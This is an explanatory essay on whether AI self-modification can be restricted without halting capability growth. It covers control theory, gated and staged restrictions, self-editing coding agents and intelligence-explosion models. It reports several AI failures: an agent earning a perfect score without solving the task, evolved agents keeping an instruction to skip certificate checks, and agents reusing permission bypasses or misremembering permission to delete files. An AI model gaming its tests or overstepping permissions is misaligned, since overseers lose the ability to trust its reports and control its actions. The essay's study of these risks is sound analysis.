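# Can an AI's self-modification be restricted without stopping its capability from growing?

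## What is self-modification, and what would it mean to restrict it?

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own weights, memory, instructions, surrounding code or training. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in a neural network that determine how the model responds to an input. The surrounding code is part of the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent that can act over many steps. Researchers build self-modifying systems because a program might improve itself faster than engineers could improve it by hand. That speed also worries AI safety researchers, because if a system changes faster than anyone can examine the changes, its operators cannot be sure what they are running.

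A change counts as self-modification only if it lasts. When a chatbot fixes an error in its draft, it changes only that answer, and the fix disappears with the conversation. If it also writes the fix into a file it loads every morning, it has changed itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks methods by how long their changes last: revised outputs vanish when the task ends, weight updates during use last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

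### What the system changes

| Part that changes | Everyday example | What a checker has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompts | An assistant notes that its user wants prices in euros and reads the note in every later conversation | A few lines of text |
| Scaffold code | A coding agent edits the script that decides when it runs its tests | A code change, readable line by line |
| Weights | A phone keyboard retrains its word predictor overnight on the suggestions its owner accepted | Numbers that nobody can read directly, so mostly the resulting behaviour |
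| Training process | A video recommender switches the measure of success in its next training run from clicks to minutes watched | A short rule whose effects appear only after training |
| Successor | A company's coding agent prepares the data and runs the training for the model that will replace it | A whole new model |

A successor is the system that results from a modification, so strictly speaking every row involves one. In the last row, the successor is a newly trained model rather than a patched version of the old one.

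Changes that are easy to read can still be hard to undo. Engineers can roll back a bad weight update, as Chen and colleagues observe, but a corrupted "skill" (a written procedure with code attached) spreads if many agents share a library.

Older papers drew the boundaries differently. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) used "self-modification" only for changes that improve nothing, such as a computer virus rewriting its own code to escape detection, and called the rest "self-improvement". A discussion of control is better served by using "self-modification" for both, because nobody knows whether a proposed change is an improvement until somebody checks it. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) noted that definitions of self-improving AI usually leave out learning, which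 adds knowledge without large structural changes, but that the distinction is less clear for neural networks, where learning and changing the program are similar.

Turchin's scheme also includes hardware. A system that rents a thousand more processors becomes more capable without changing its weights or code, so a rule against self-modification alone would not prevent this.

### Tuning, programming, and helping people build the next model

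A self-optimising system tunes itself toward a fixed measure. Genetic algorithms are the standard example. The program generates variants of a solution, scores them, and produces the next batch from the best. These gains tend to run out. Yampolskiy describes applying an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, to its own source code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain falls to zero.

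Self-programming goes further, because the system writes new code and adds it to itself. Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy surveys, held that self-programming has to proceed by experiment, since proving each new piece of code correct is intractable. If they are right, anyone checking such a system will have to rely mostly on test results.

The safety of a self-modification depends on how the change is evaluated, as well as on whether the system is self-optimising or self-programming. Chen and colleagues distinguish "bounded self-refinement", where a fixed outside test determines what counts as better, from open-ended improvement, where the system also changes the test. An agent can write a great deal of new code for itself and still be bounded, provided that it cannot change the test. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded, with people auditing the outcomes.

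In a third arrangement, an AI helps people build the next model. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive improvement, as opposed to direct improvement, where the system itself is responsible for every modification. He had already seen teams of people and machines do well in chess and theorem proving. The arrangement is now ordinary practice at AI companies. Chen and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. A ban on systems that rewrite themselves would not clearly cover this, since a person has to approve the AI's changes. But if that person approves everything after a glance, the process is close to direct improvement.

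### How self-improvement became the worst case for control

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improved version is better at producing the next improvement. The compiler does not qualify because its second version runs faster but is no better at finding further speedups.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under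 control. As Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote the passage usually omit that condition. They also omit the article's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The argument does not establish that an "explosion" would follow. J. Storrs Hall observed that people might build an artificial intellect equal to their own, which could then build another equal, without either being capable of unlimited self-improvement. Good's definition does not settle whether each round would make the next one easier.

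Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI". LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry defines it as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many iterations, so the outcome would depend on the starting conditions. This makes the control problem harder than in Good's account, because the people who wrote the first version have no part in the later ones. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, summarises the standard account that grew from these sources, in which an AI that could improve itself would keep doing so until nobody could control the result, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. He disputes the claim that the AI would want to improve itself.

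In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asked whether people can control advanced AI at all, and used recursively self-improving superintelligence as his test case. He followed cryptography and complexity theory, where analysts study the worst case because a method that handles it will also handle easier ones. His example of the easiest case was a static program that plays tic-tac-toe, which people can verify line by line and control in every sense. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), uses the same worst case.

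This choice limits his negative result. Although a solution for the hardest case would also work for easier ones, the impossibility of solving the hardest case doesn't rule out solving the others. Most systems that people might restrict lie between tic-tac-toe and superintelligence, and Yampolskiy left those to future work.

### What control would mean

Controllability is the degree to which people can predict, correct, stop and reverse what a system does. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, defines the term more narrowly. A system is controllable if some signal can move it into any of its possible states. Control theory also defines observability, the ability to work out a system's internal state from its outputs. For self-modification, observability matters as much as controllability, because an operator with a perfect off switch has no reason to press it if they cannot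 tell that an update went wrong.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
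- Under delegated control it waits for no order. It stops at a gym, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The same scale applies when an operator tells a system to stop modifying itself. Under explicit control, the system stops partway through the update, which may leave a broken program. Under implicit control, it first returns to the last working version. An aligned system would try to work out which change had alarmed the operator, and might continue with the others. A delegated system would keep making whatever changes it judged good for people. Operators depend more on the system's judgement at each step along this scale, and self-modification can alter that judgement.

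Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds guarantees both safety and control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox in which a machine ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does. This proves that no machine can obey every possible order, but it is a weak argument in practice, because a passenger whose car obeys all but self-contradictory orders has lost nothing she could want. His case against delegated control is much stronger and nearly true by definition, since a machine that acts on its own view of people's good has taken the decision away from them. He argues that the two middle kinds trade safety against control without guaranteeing either. He also draws on impossibility theorems from several fields, and how strongly they support his thesis depends on what an automated check can establish.

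The paper also reports opposing opinions. Yudkowsky thought programmers could, in principle and with great difficulty, build an AI that improves itself while knowably keeping the preferences they chose. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, held that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible, unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Yampolskiy replies that the optimists offer opinions and that the burden of proof lies with them. His reply is fair if the standard is a guarantee, but an operator who wants to know whether a particular restriction lowers the risk needs less than that.

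Yampolskiy writes that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform". He doesn't specify there what a restricted system fails to outperform, but he probably means rival systems, since he argues elsewhere in the paper that less restricted designs would win a competition with more restricted ones. On that reading, restriction need not stop growth, because a system can trail its rivals and still become more capable every year. He allows for a middle position, in which developers give up some capability for some control and get a system that is still very beneficial and carries limited risk. He also suggests building collections of powerful narrow systems instead of one general one, in the hope of keeping superhuman performance in certain domains.

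### The forms a restriction can take

A ban forbids some kind of self-modification outright. The Alignment Forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues for a moratorium on AI that runs in a loop without human judgement. Its author expects this to reduce but not remove the danger of runaway improvement, and guesses that it "perhaps makes us 20% safer".

A narrower rule limits which parts may change. Yampolskiy, using a term from Nivel and colleagues, says a system has "bounded autonomy" when some of its elements are closed to self-modification. Chen and colleagues describe a working example in SHARP, a method for financial trading agents. The part that evolves is a structured set of trading rules, which people can audit, compare across versions and roll back. SHARP's developers argue that the restriction also makes errors easier to diagnose, because markets are noisy and, if prompts could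 be rewritten without limit, nobody could tell a flaw in the agent's logic from an unlucky week. Any such limit is usually code too, so the code that enforces it must also be closed to modification. Turchin lists removing restrictions among the rewrites that an AI might attempt, and proposes a second layer that takes effect if the first one breaks.

When each change requires approval, a proposer, which may be the system itself, suggests a modification, and a gate accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. The gate can be a person, a program or both. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: a person reviews every change, an automatic signal evaluates changes while people audit the results and decide on deployment, or the system runs in a closed loop with no human review. Only the first is human approval in the strict sense, and most current research uses the second.

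A limit on pace caps the number or size of the changes an AI may make to itself in a given period, so that checking can keep up. Checking takes time even in chess, where the result of each game is clear. A chess programmer told Turchin that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess engine takes more than 10,000 games between the old version and the new, or about a day on a home computer.

Staged release expands an AI's capability, autonomy or access in steps, and each step requires evidence of control at the previous one. A pace limit requires only that enough time has passed before the next step.

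Developers can combine these forms. A company might let its agent edit its own notes freely, require a person's approval for scaffold code, and forbid any change to the gate.

### The dilemma in two premises

The fear that restriction must stop growth rests on two premises:

1. High capability needs self-modification that runs faster than people can check it.
2. Control needs people to check each change.

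If both premises are true, developers must either let the changes through unchecked and lose control, or hold them back for checking and lose the capability. If either premise is false, developers don't have to make that choice.

Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 changes a day and its reviewers can examine 50. Limiting the system to reviewed changes would still let its capability grow if 50 well-chosen changes bring nearly all the available improvement, or if capability comes mainly from elsewhere, such as larger models that people train in the ordinary way. The system could also make unreviewed changes and stay under control if an automatic gate can safely approve or reject the other 950, or if the system reliably keeps its goals and accepts correction through changes that nobody has read. In each case it could go on improving under control, though perhaps more slowly than with no restriction.

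The first premise depends mainly on whether rapid capability growth requires AI to improve AI. The record of systems that already rewrite themselves is also relevant, as is the measured effort of human verification, which determines how large the gap between 50 and 1,000 really is. The second premise depends on whether an automated check can tell safe changes from unsafe ones, and on whether a system that rewrites itself would keep its goals and accept limits. Staged release is an attempt to allow for some truth in both premises by letting capability rise only as far as people have shown they can control it.

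## What have systems that rewrite themselves gained, and what went wrong?

Researchers have built several agents that edit their own scaffolds, and the best-documented ones have at least doubled their scores on coding tests. In those experiments the researchers kept the underlying model and the test out of the agents' reach, so the results show what self-modification can achieve inside a boundary. Comparisons between the experiments give some idea of how much the boundary limits the gains.

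### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own Python code, while the weights of the language model behind it never change. They gave the first version only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file.

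Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children),

where the score is the share of test tasks solved, from 0 to 1. The first factor favours agents that solve more tasks, and the second favours agents with few descendants. An agent that solves half its tasks starts out about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children and the weaker one still has none, their chances are about equal. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents with few descendants.

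A second language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It describes one general improvement, phrased like a request to a software engineer, and the parent makes that change to its own code to produce a new agent. Because o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, answers could leak into the new agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the code changes and found no sign of this.

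The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and if it does well enough, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to attempt 200 in total. To enter the archive, an agent only has to run and still be able to edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Its score then determines how often it becomes a parent itself.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. On Polyglot, a less widely used benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench in February 2026, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest, but comparing the first agent with the last is still informative because both used the same model and attempted the same kind of task.

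Most of the useful edits would look familiar to a programmer. The agent gave itself a tool for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a single passage. It also began making several attempts at a task and having another model pick the best one. Many other edits were harmful. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, which they needed to do to continue modifying themselves.

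### Which parts of the loop produced the gain

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the loop one at a time and reran it. The Polyglot figures here come from a 50-task sample, on which the full system scored higher than on the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
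| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, improvements to one agent could not help with editing the next. The SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39%, which is 19 of the 30 points gained in the full run. The other 11 points may overstate the benefit of an editor that improves as it goes, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-editor run about $10,000. But the fixed editor's gains tapered off early, so a larger budget might not have helped it much.

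Removing the archive did far more damage. One bad edit then hampered every later version, and on Polyglot the system gained nothing. With the archive, the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent survived two temporary setbacks. At rounds 4 and 56, a new agent scored below its parent, but its descendants later outscored every earlier version. A gate that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both agents and ended that lineage.

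A restriction rejecting every change that lowers a score can block later gains, and it may not make the system any safer. The archive also makes bad changes tolerable, because it keeps agents that turn out badly and lets the search go back to an earlier one.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agent evolved on SWE-bench to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The agent evolved on Polyglot kept much less of an advantage with new models. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6%. The researchers read both results as evidence that the gains generalise, but the small Polyglot gains suggest that much of what the search found there suited only the model it had used, OpenAI's o3-mini.

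Three runs of the loop on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain there did not come from one lucky run. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The better agents tended to cost more to run because they used the model more. Zhang and colleagues left open whether more rounds would have brought further gains.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding scores don't show how much its self-improvement depends on the task being coding. o1 looks for improvements by following a fixed instruction that people wrote for coding tasks. The improvements can compound only because the test and the self-editing both require coding skill. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result.

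In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent received little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The model, the evaluator, the task data and the number of rounds stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

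On coding, the extra freedom made little difference. The hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the earlier system's. The larger effects came from tasks unlike coding:

- In paper review, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. Median accuracy on unseen papers reached 0.71, against 0.63 for an existing reviewing agent that people had designed.
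- In robotics, the agent wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on walking, and the final test asked for a function that would raise the robot's torso as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, against 0.348 for a simple reward for height, because the robot learned to jump instead of standing tall.

The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the later gain came from learning the right format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored a median of 0.0 on both tasks. When people rewrote its fixed instruction for the new tasks, it reached 0.59 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' advantage over that customised version was not statistically significant. In these tests, letting the system edit its own improvement procedure saved people the work of customising it, but may have had no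 other benefit.

The clearest evidence that a system improved its ability to improve comes from a transfer experiment. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent so that it could change the graders but not itself. After 50 rounds, the transferred meta agents raised grading accuracy by a median of 0.62, while the original meta agent raised it by 0.0. Transferring only the evolved task agents brought a median gain of 0.10, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the evolved procedure for making changes.

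The features that evolved included a record of past scores and a written memory. One memory entry concerned a paper reviewer. Version 55 was 63% accurate but rejected too many papers. Later edits softened the prompt, and version 66 accepted 94% of papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent recorded that phrases such as "critical yet fair" had made the reviewer lenient, and it went back to explicit criteria for rejection. A few words in the prompt had greatly changed the reviewer's behaviour, and the change was visible because the test stayed fixed.

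The inherited skill gave later runs a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the best score they could reach. When Zhang and colleagues let every part of the system evolve for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Starting from a strong human-built grader brought a modest gain, from 56.1% to 60.1% accuracy on the full benchmark.

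Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the reason, and state that the experiments do not establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

| | *Darwin Gödel Machine* | *Hyperagents* |
|---|---|---|
| What could change | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The same, plus the procedure that proposes changes |
| What stayed fixed | Model, benchmark, archive, parent selection, instruction for finding improvements | Model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, parent selection in the main runs |
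| What judged success | Automatic tests of code | Automatic tests, past conference decisions, a robot simulator, expert grades |
| Gain | SWE-bench 20.0% to 50.0%; Polyglot 14.2% to 30.7% | Polyglot 8.4% to 26.7%; paper review 0.0 to 0.71; robotics 0.060 to 0.372 |
| Cost | About $22,000 and two weeks for a SWE-bench run | About 84 million tokens (word fragments) for 100 rounds of review and robotics |
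| Levelled off? | Unknown after 80 rounds | Yes, within a few hundred rounds |

### Systems that change other parts

Later coding agents vary the same design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, or groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. This suits a search in which a weak agent can have strong descendants. Live-SWE-agent edits its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. A person who wanted to approve its changes would therefore have to interrupt the work, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine makes its changes between rounds.

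Some systems change the model itself. SEAL, a 2025 method for "self-adapting" language models, updates a model's weights using data the model generated. A reviewer can read that data but not the resulting weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better algorithms, and Chen and colleagues list it among systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. Such a system can help developers build its successors faster without editing its own code.

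The most impressive gain from a system that changed its own weights predates all of these. In 2017, neural networks trained through self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Zhang and colleagues point out that people designed the learning algorithm and that it stayed fixed. The rules of the game provided a test that the program could neither alter nor misread. The result shows that a system can far exceed human ability while people control both how it learns and what counts as success, at least where success is as clearly defined as it is in these games.

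### What went wrong

The gate filtered out broken agents, the most basic failure, but other failures passed its test. In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

A security experiment on hyperagents shows how a bad change can outlast its cause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Roesner and Kohno tampered with the benchmark that drove the system's evolution, adding tasks that used self-signed certificates. A certificate lets a program confirm that it has reached the right website, but no outside party vouches for a self-signed one. In response, the meta agent added a lasting instruction for the task agent to skip the certificate check.

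Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code even for harmless tasks unrelated to the tampered ones. They continued to do so after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark and let the system evolve further, probably because skipping the check didn't lower their scores. A clean benchmark can reward good code without including any task that penalises this flaw, so selection would not favour versions without the instruction.

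Roesner and Kohno planted the cause themselves, so their experiment shows that such inheritance can happen, but not how often it would happen by accident. It also shows that going back to good tests is a poor substitute for finding and removing the change. Someone could have found this change because it was a readable line of instructions, but the same habit in a model's weights would have been much harder to locate.

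Ordinary adaptation can also weaken safety, even without an attacker. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which harmless fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) made a model less safe, and others in which accumulated experience did the same. They also cite work in which the scores used to decide whether to accept an update rose while correctness on an outside check fell. A large stock of stored procedures may also make it harder for an agent to retrieve the right one.

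Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain why such losses can build up. They imagine two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a skill, earns a high score with it, and uses it again, and a model trained on that agent's work may learn the same shortcut. The loss builds up when the test rewards finished tasks and doesn't penalize permission violations.

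Agents that keep memories face a related risk, because they can store what worked and forget the conditions that made it acceptable. Some researchers call the result "misevolution". Gong and colleagues mention one benchmark that links unauthorised actions to false memories of being given permission. For example, if a person once tells an agent that it may delete old files, the agent could months later remember this as general permission to delete files.

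There is less evidence that self-modification steadily erodes safety than these examples might suggest. Gong and colleagues caution that many of the relevant studies examined a single round of training or a single attack, and so do not by themselves show a decline over successive updates. To show that, researchers would have to measure the same safety property after every change, and few have done so. Pu and colleagues find that evaluations of systems with reusable improvement procedures focus more on capability than on whether safety constraints survive.

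The two main experiments have the same gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents it produced. They monitored performance and code changes, but the main benchmarks measured only whether the code worked, so an agent that had come to handle passwords less securely could have scored just as well.

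### What the fixed parts contributed

The two projects made more of the system editable in stages, so the effect of each stage can be examined. Making the improvement procedure editable helped little on coding tasks but a great deal on other tasks, because it removed a fixed instruction that was poorly suited to them.

Letting the system change how it chose parents did not clearly improve its scores. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the hyperagents rewrite the rule. In every run, the hyperagents soon reinvented a well-known method for balancing promising options against untried ones. The average score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rule the system could edit, and 0.532 with the rule people had written. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no reason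 to think that keeping the rule fixed held the system back.

Zhang and colleagues never let the system edit the evaluator, partly to prevent the system from gaming it and partly to keep runs comparable. If an agent could change its own test, a higher score might mean only that the test had become easier. The fixed evaluator guided the search towards useful changes and gave people a reason to believe the reported gains.

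Studies of other kinds of self-improvement have found similar results. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the signal used to check it is stronger. Formal proof checkers provide the strongest signal, and a model's opinion of its own work provides the weakest. They cite an influential finding that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, repeated revision improved fluency and style more than accuracy. An outside check adds information that the system lacks, so removing it can reduce capability as well as control.

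The gains so far are therefore evidence for restricted self-modification. They don't show that unrestricted self-modification would do worse, because neither project tried it. There is also a serious argument that the restrictions will begin to limit progress more. If the hyperagents levelled off because their tasks and evaluator never changed, a system that has exhausted one set of tests needs new ones, and Zhang and colleagues propose letting tasks and evaluators evolve along with the agent. People could supply the new tests instead, with some delay, but neither project compared these two approaches.

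The two projects also did not test human approval as a restriction. Both accepted changes automatically, though people watched the runs and could study the logs. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could eventually evolve far faster than people can audit them. The 2025 experiment produced only eighty new agents in about two weeks, fewer than six a day, so one programmer could probably have read each change. *Hyperagents* estimates that evaluation used about 60% of the tokens in its review and robotics runs. Much of the waiting in such a system comes from testing whether changes work, which a developer would have to do with or without a human approver.

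On Polyglot, the choice of frozen model may have mattered more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits to its own scaffold. With o3-mini, 80 rounds of self-modification raised its score from 14.2% to 30.7%, but the unmodified starting agent scored 32.0% when Zhang and colleagues gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The edits mattered more on SWE-bench, where switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the starting agent's score and the evolved scaffold tripled it.

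## Does rapid capability growth require AI to improve AI?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent scored higher on Polyglot when it used stronger models. People had developed those models in the ordinary way, designing the training and deciding which experiments to run. AI companies have since handed much of that work to their own models. If capability could not have kept growing without their help, restricting those models would stop growth, and the first premise of the dilemma would be close to true. If the models mainly save time, a company that restricts them would still improve its AI, but more slowly.

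### The case that people become the bottleneck

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A laboratory that wants to keep improving at the same rate therefore has to put in more effort every year. It can buy more compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, but it can't keep doubling its staff, because skilled researchers are few and take years to train. Eventually, the shortage of researchers limits progress. A company with an AI researcher, however, could run as many copies of it as its chips allow. According to this argument, only AI systems that do the research themselves can supply the effort needed for further progress.

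METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, made a similar argument in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It said a marked speed-up at the company would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast. This argument is about faster progress, and a laboratory content with its present pace, or a slower one, needs much less.

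The argument also has a commercial version. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan, and reports the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. But a company can fall behind its rivals and still improve, and a rule that applied to all the laboratories would remove most of the disadvantage.

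### Growth before AI wrote much of the code

Evidence from 2023 and 2024 counts against the claim that rapid capability growth strictly requires AI to improve AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. By that rule, task length grew about tenfold. Yet Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was in the low single digits of percent before February 2025.

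Progress also sped up in those years. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. It also points to a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, in human working time. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted unseen data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it.

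The 90% acceleration happened when people still wrote nearly all the code, yet it was about as large as the one METR later measured at Anthropic. So a sharp increase in pace doesn't require an automated researcher.

Defenders of the necessity argument can reasonably reply that companies were also increasing their compute rapidly in those years, and can't do so forever. They can also point out that AI's share of code is a narrow measure of its contribution, because a model can also generate training data or grade another model's answers. The record shows that rapid growth was possible with AI in a minor role, but not that the same methods would have kept working through 2026.

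### How strong the feedback would have to be

Forecasters use a simple model of what would happen if AI did all the research. It tracks software capability, which is how much a laboratory can do with a fixed stock of chips. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as capable. If r is 0.5, researchers must quadruple cumulative effort to double the software's capability.

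Suppose that research is fully automated and that compute doesn't limit it. Each doubling of capability then has two effects:

1. The next doubling takes more work. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling of capability, so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. The work goes twice as fast, because the software doing it is twice as capable.

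Dividing the first effect by the second gives the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the doubling times are as follows:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 9.9 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4 years |

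When r is above 1, the AI's growing ability outweighs the growing difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. At 1.2, the acceleration looks undramatic for several years. But the formula, taken literally, implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years, which is impossible. Software must eventually approach the chips' limits, and r would fall as it does.

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress can still be fast enough to worry about. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. If full automation multiplied research effort by eight at the start, the first doubling would take six weeks, and even at r = 0.7 the laboratory would get through five doublings in about 15 months. The people checking those changes would struggle long before anyone could tell whether the process was going to run away.

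Estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Researchers can observe only the returns to human effort, so they have to assume that automated effort would have the same returns. A piece by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, published by METR in July 2026, covers a new economic model of whether feedback from AI research could become strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

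### What limited compute does to the model

AIs that do research need chips both to run themselves and to run their experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AIs' research ability doesn't double their useful research, because they end up waiting for experimental results.

The model can include this by letting each doubling of capability multiply research effort by 2^a, where a lies between 0 and 1. When a is 1, compute doesn't limit research. When a is 0, better AI researchers don't speed up research, because experiments limit its pace. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2 and a at 0.5, successive doublings take 12, 15.1 and 19 months, whereas they would get shorter if a were 1. With a at 0.5, r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

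The value of a is as uncertain as that of r. The limit loosens somewhat as capability rises, because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs and a better researcher chooses more informative experiments. Companies also keep buying chips. But a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large training run, and the only sure way to find out is to do the large run. Someone who thinks most of the difficulty is in getting methods to work at large scale should expect a low a, and therefore a loop that depends on how fast its owners can build data centres.

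### Measuring AI's share of the work

None of this matters much if AI still contributes little to research. Several measures of its contribution appeared in 2026, and they differ partly because they count different things.

Anthropic's automation index rates Claude's role in the company's research and development. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning that it did the work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Naam points out that, on the same index, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks and completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure who does a task and are little evidence of whether the task took less time.

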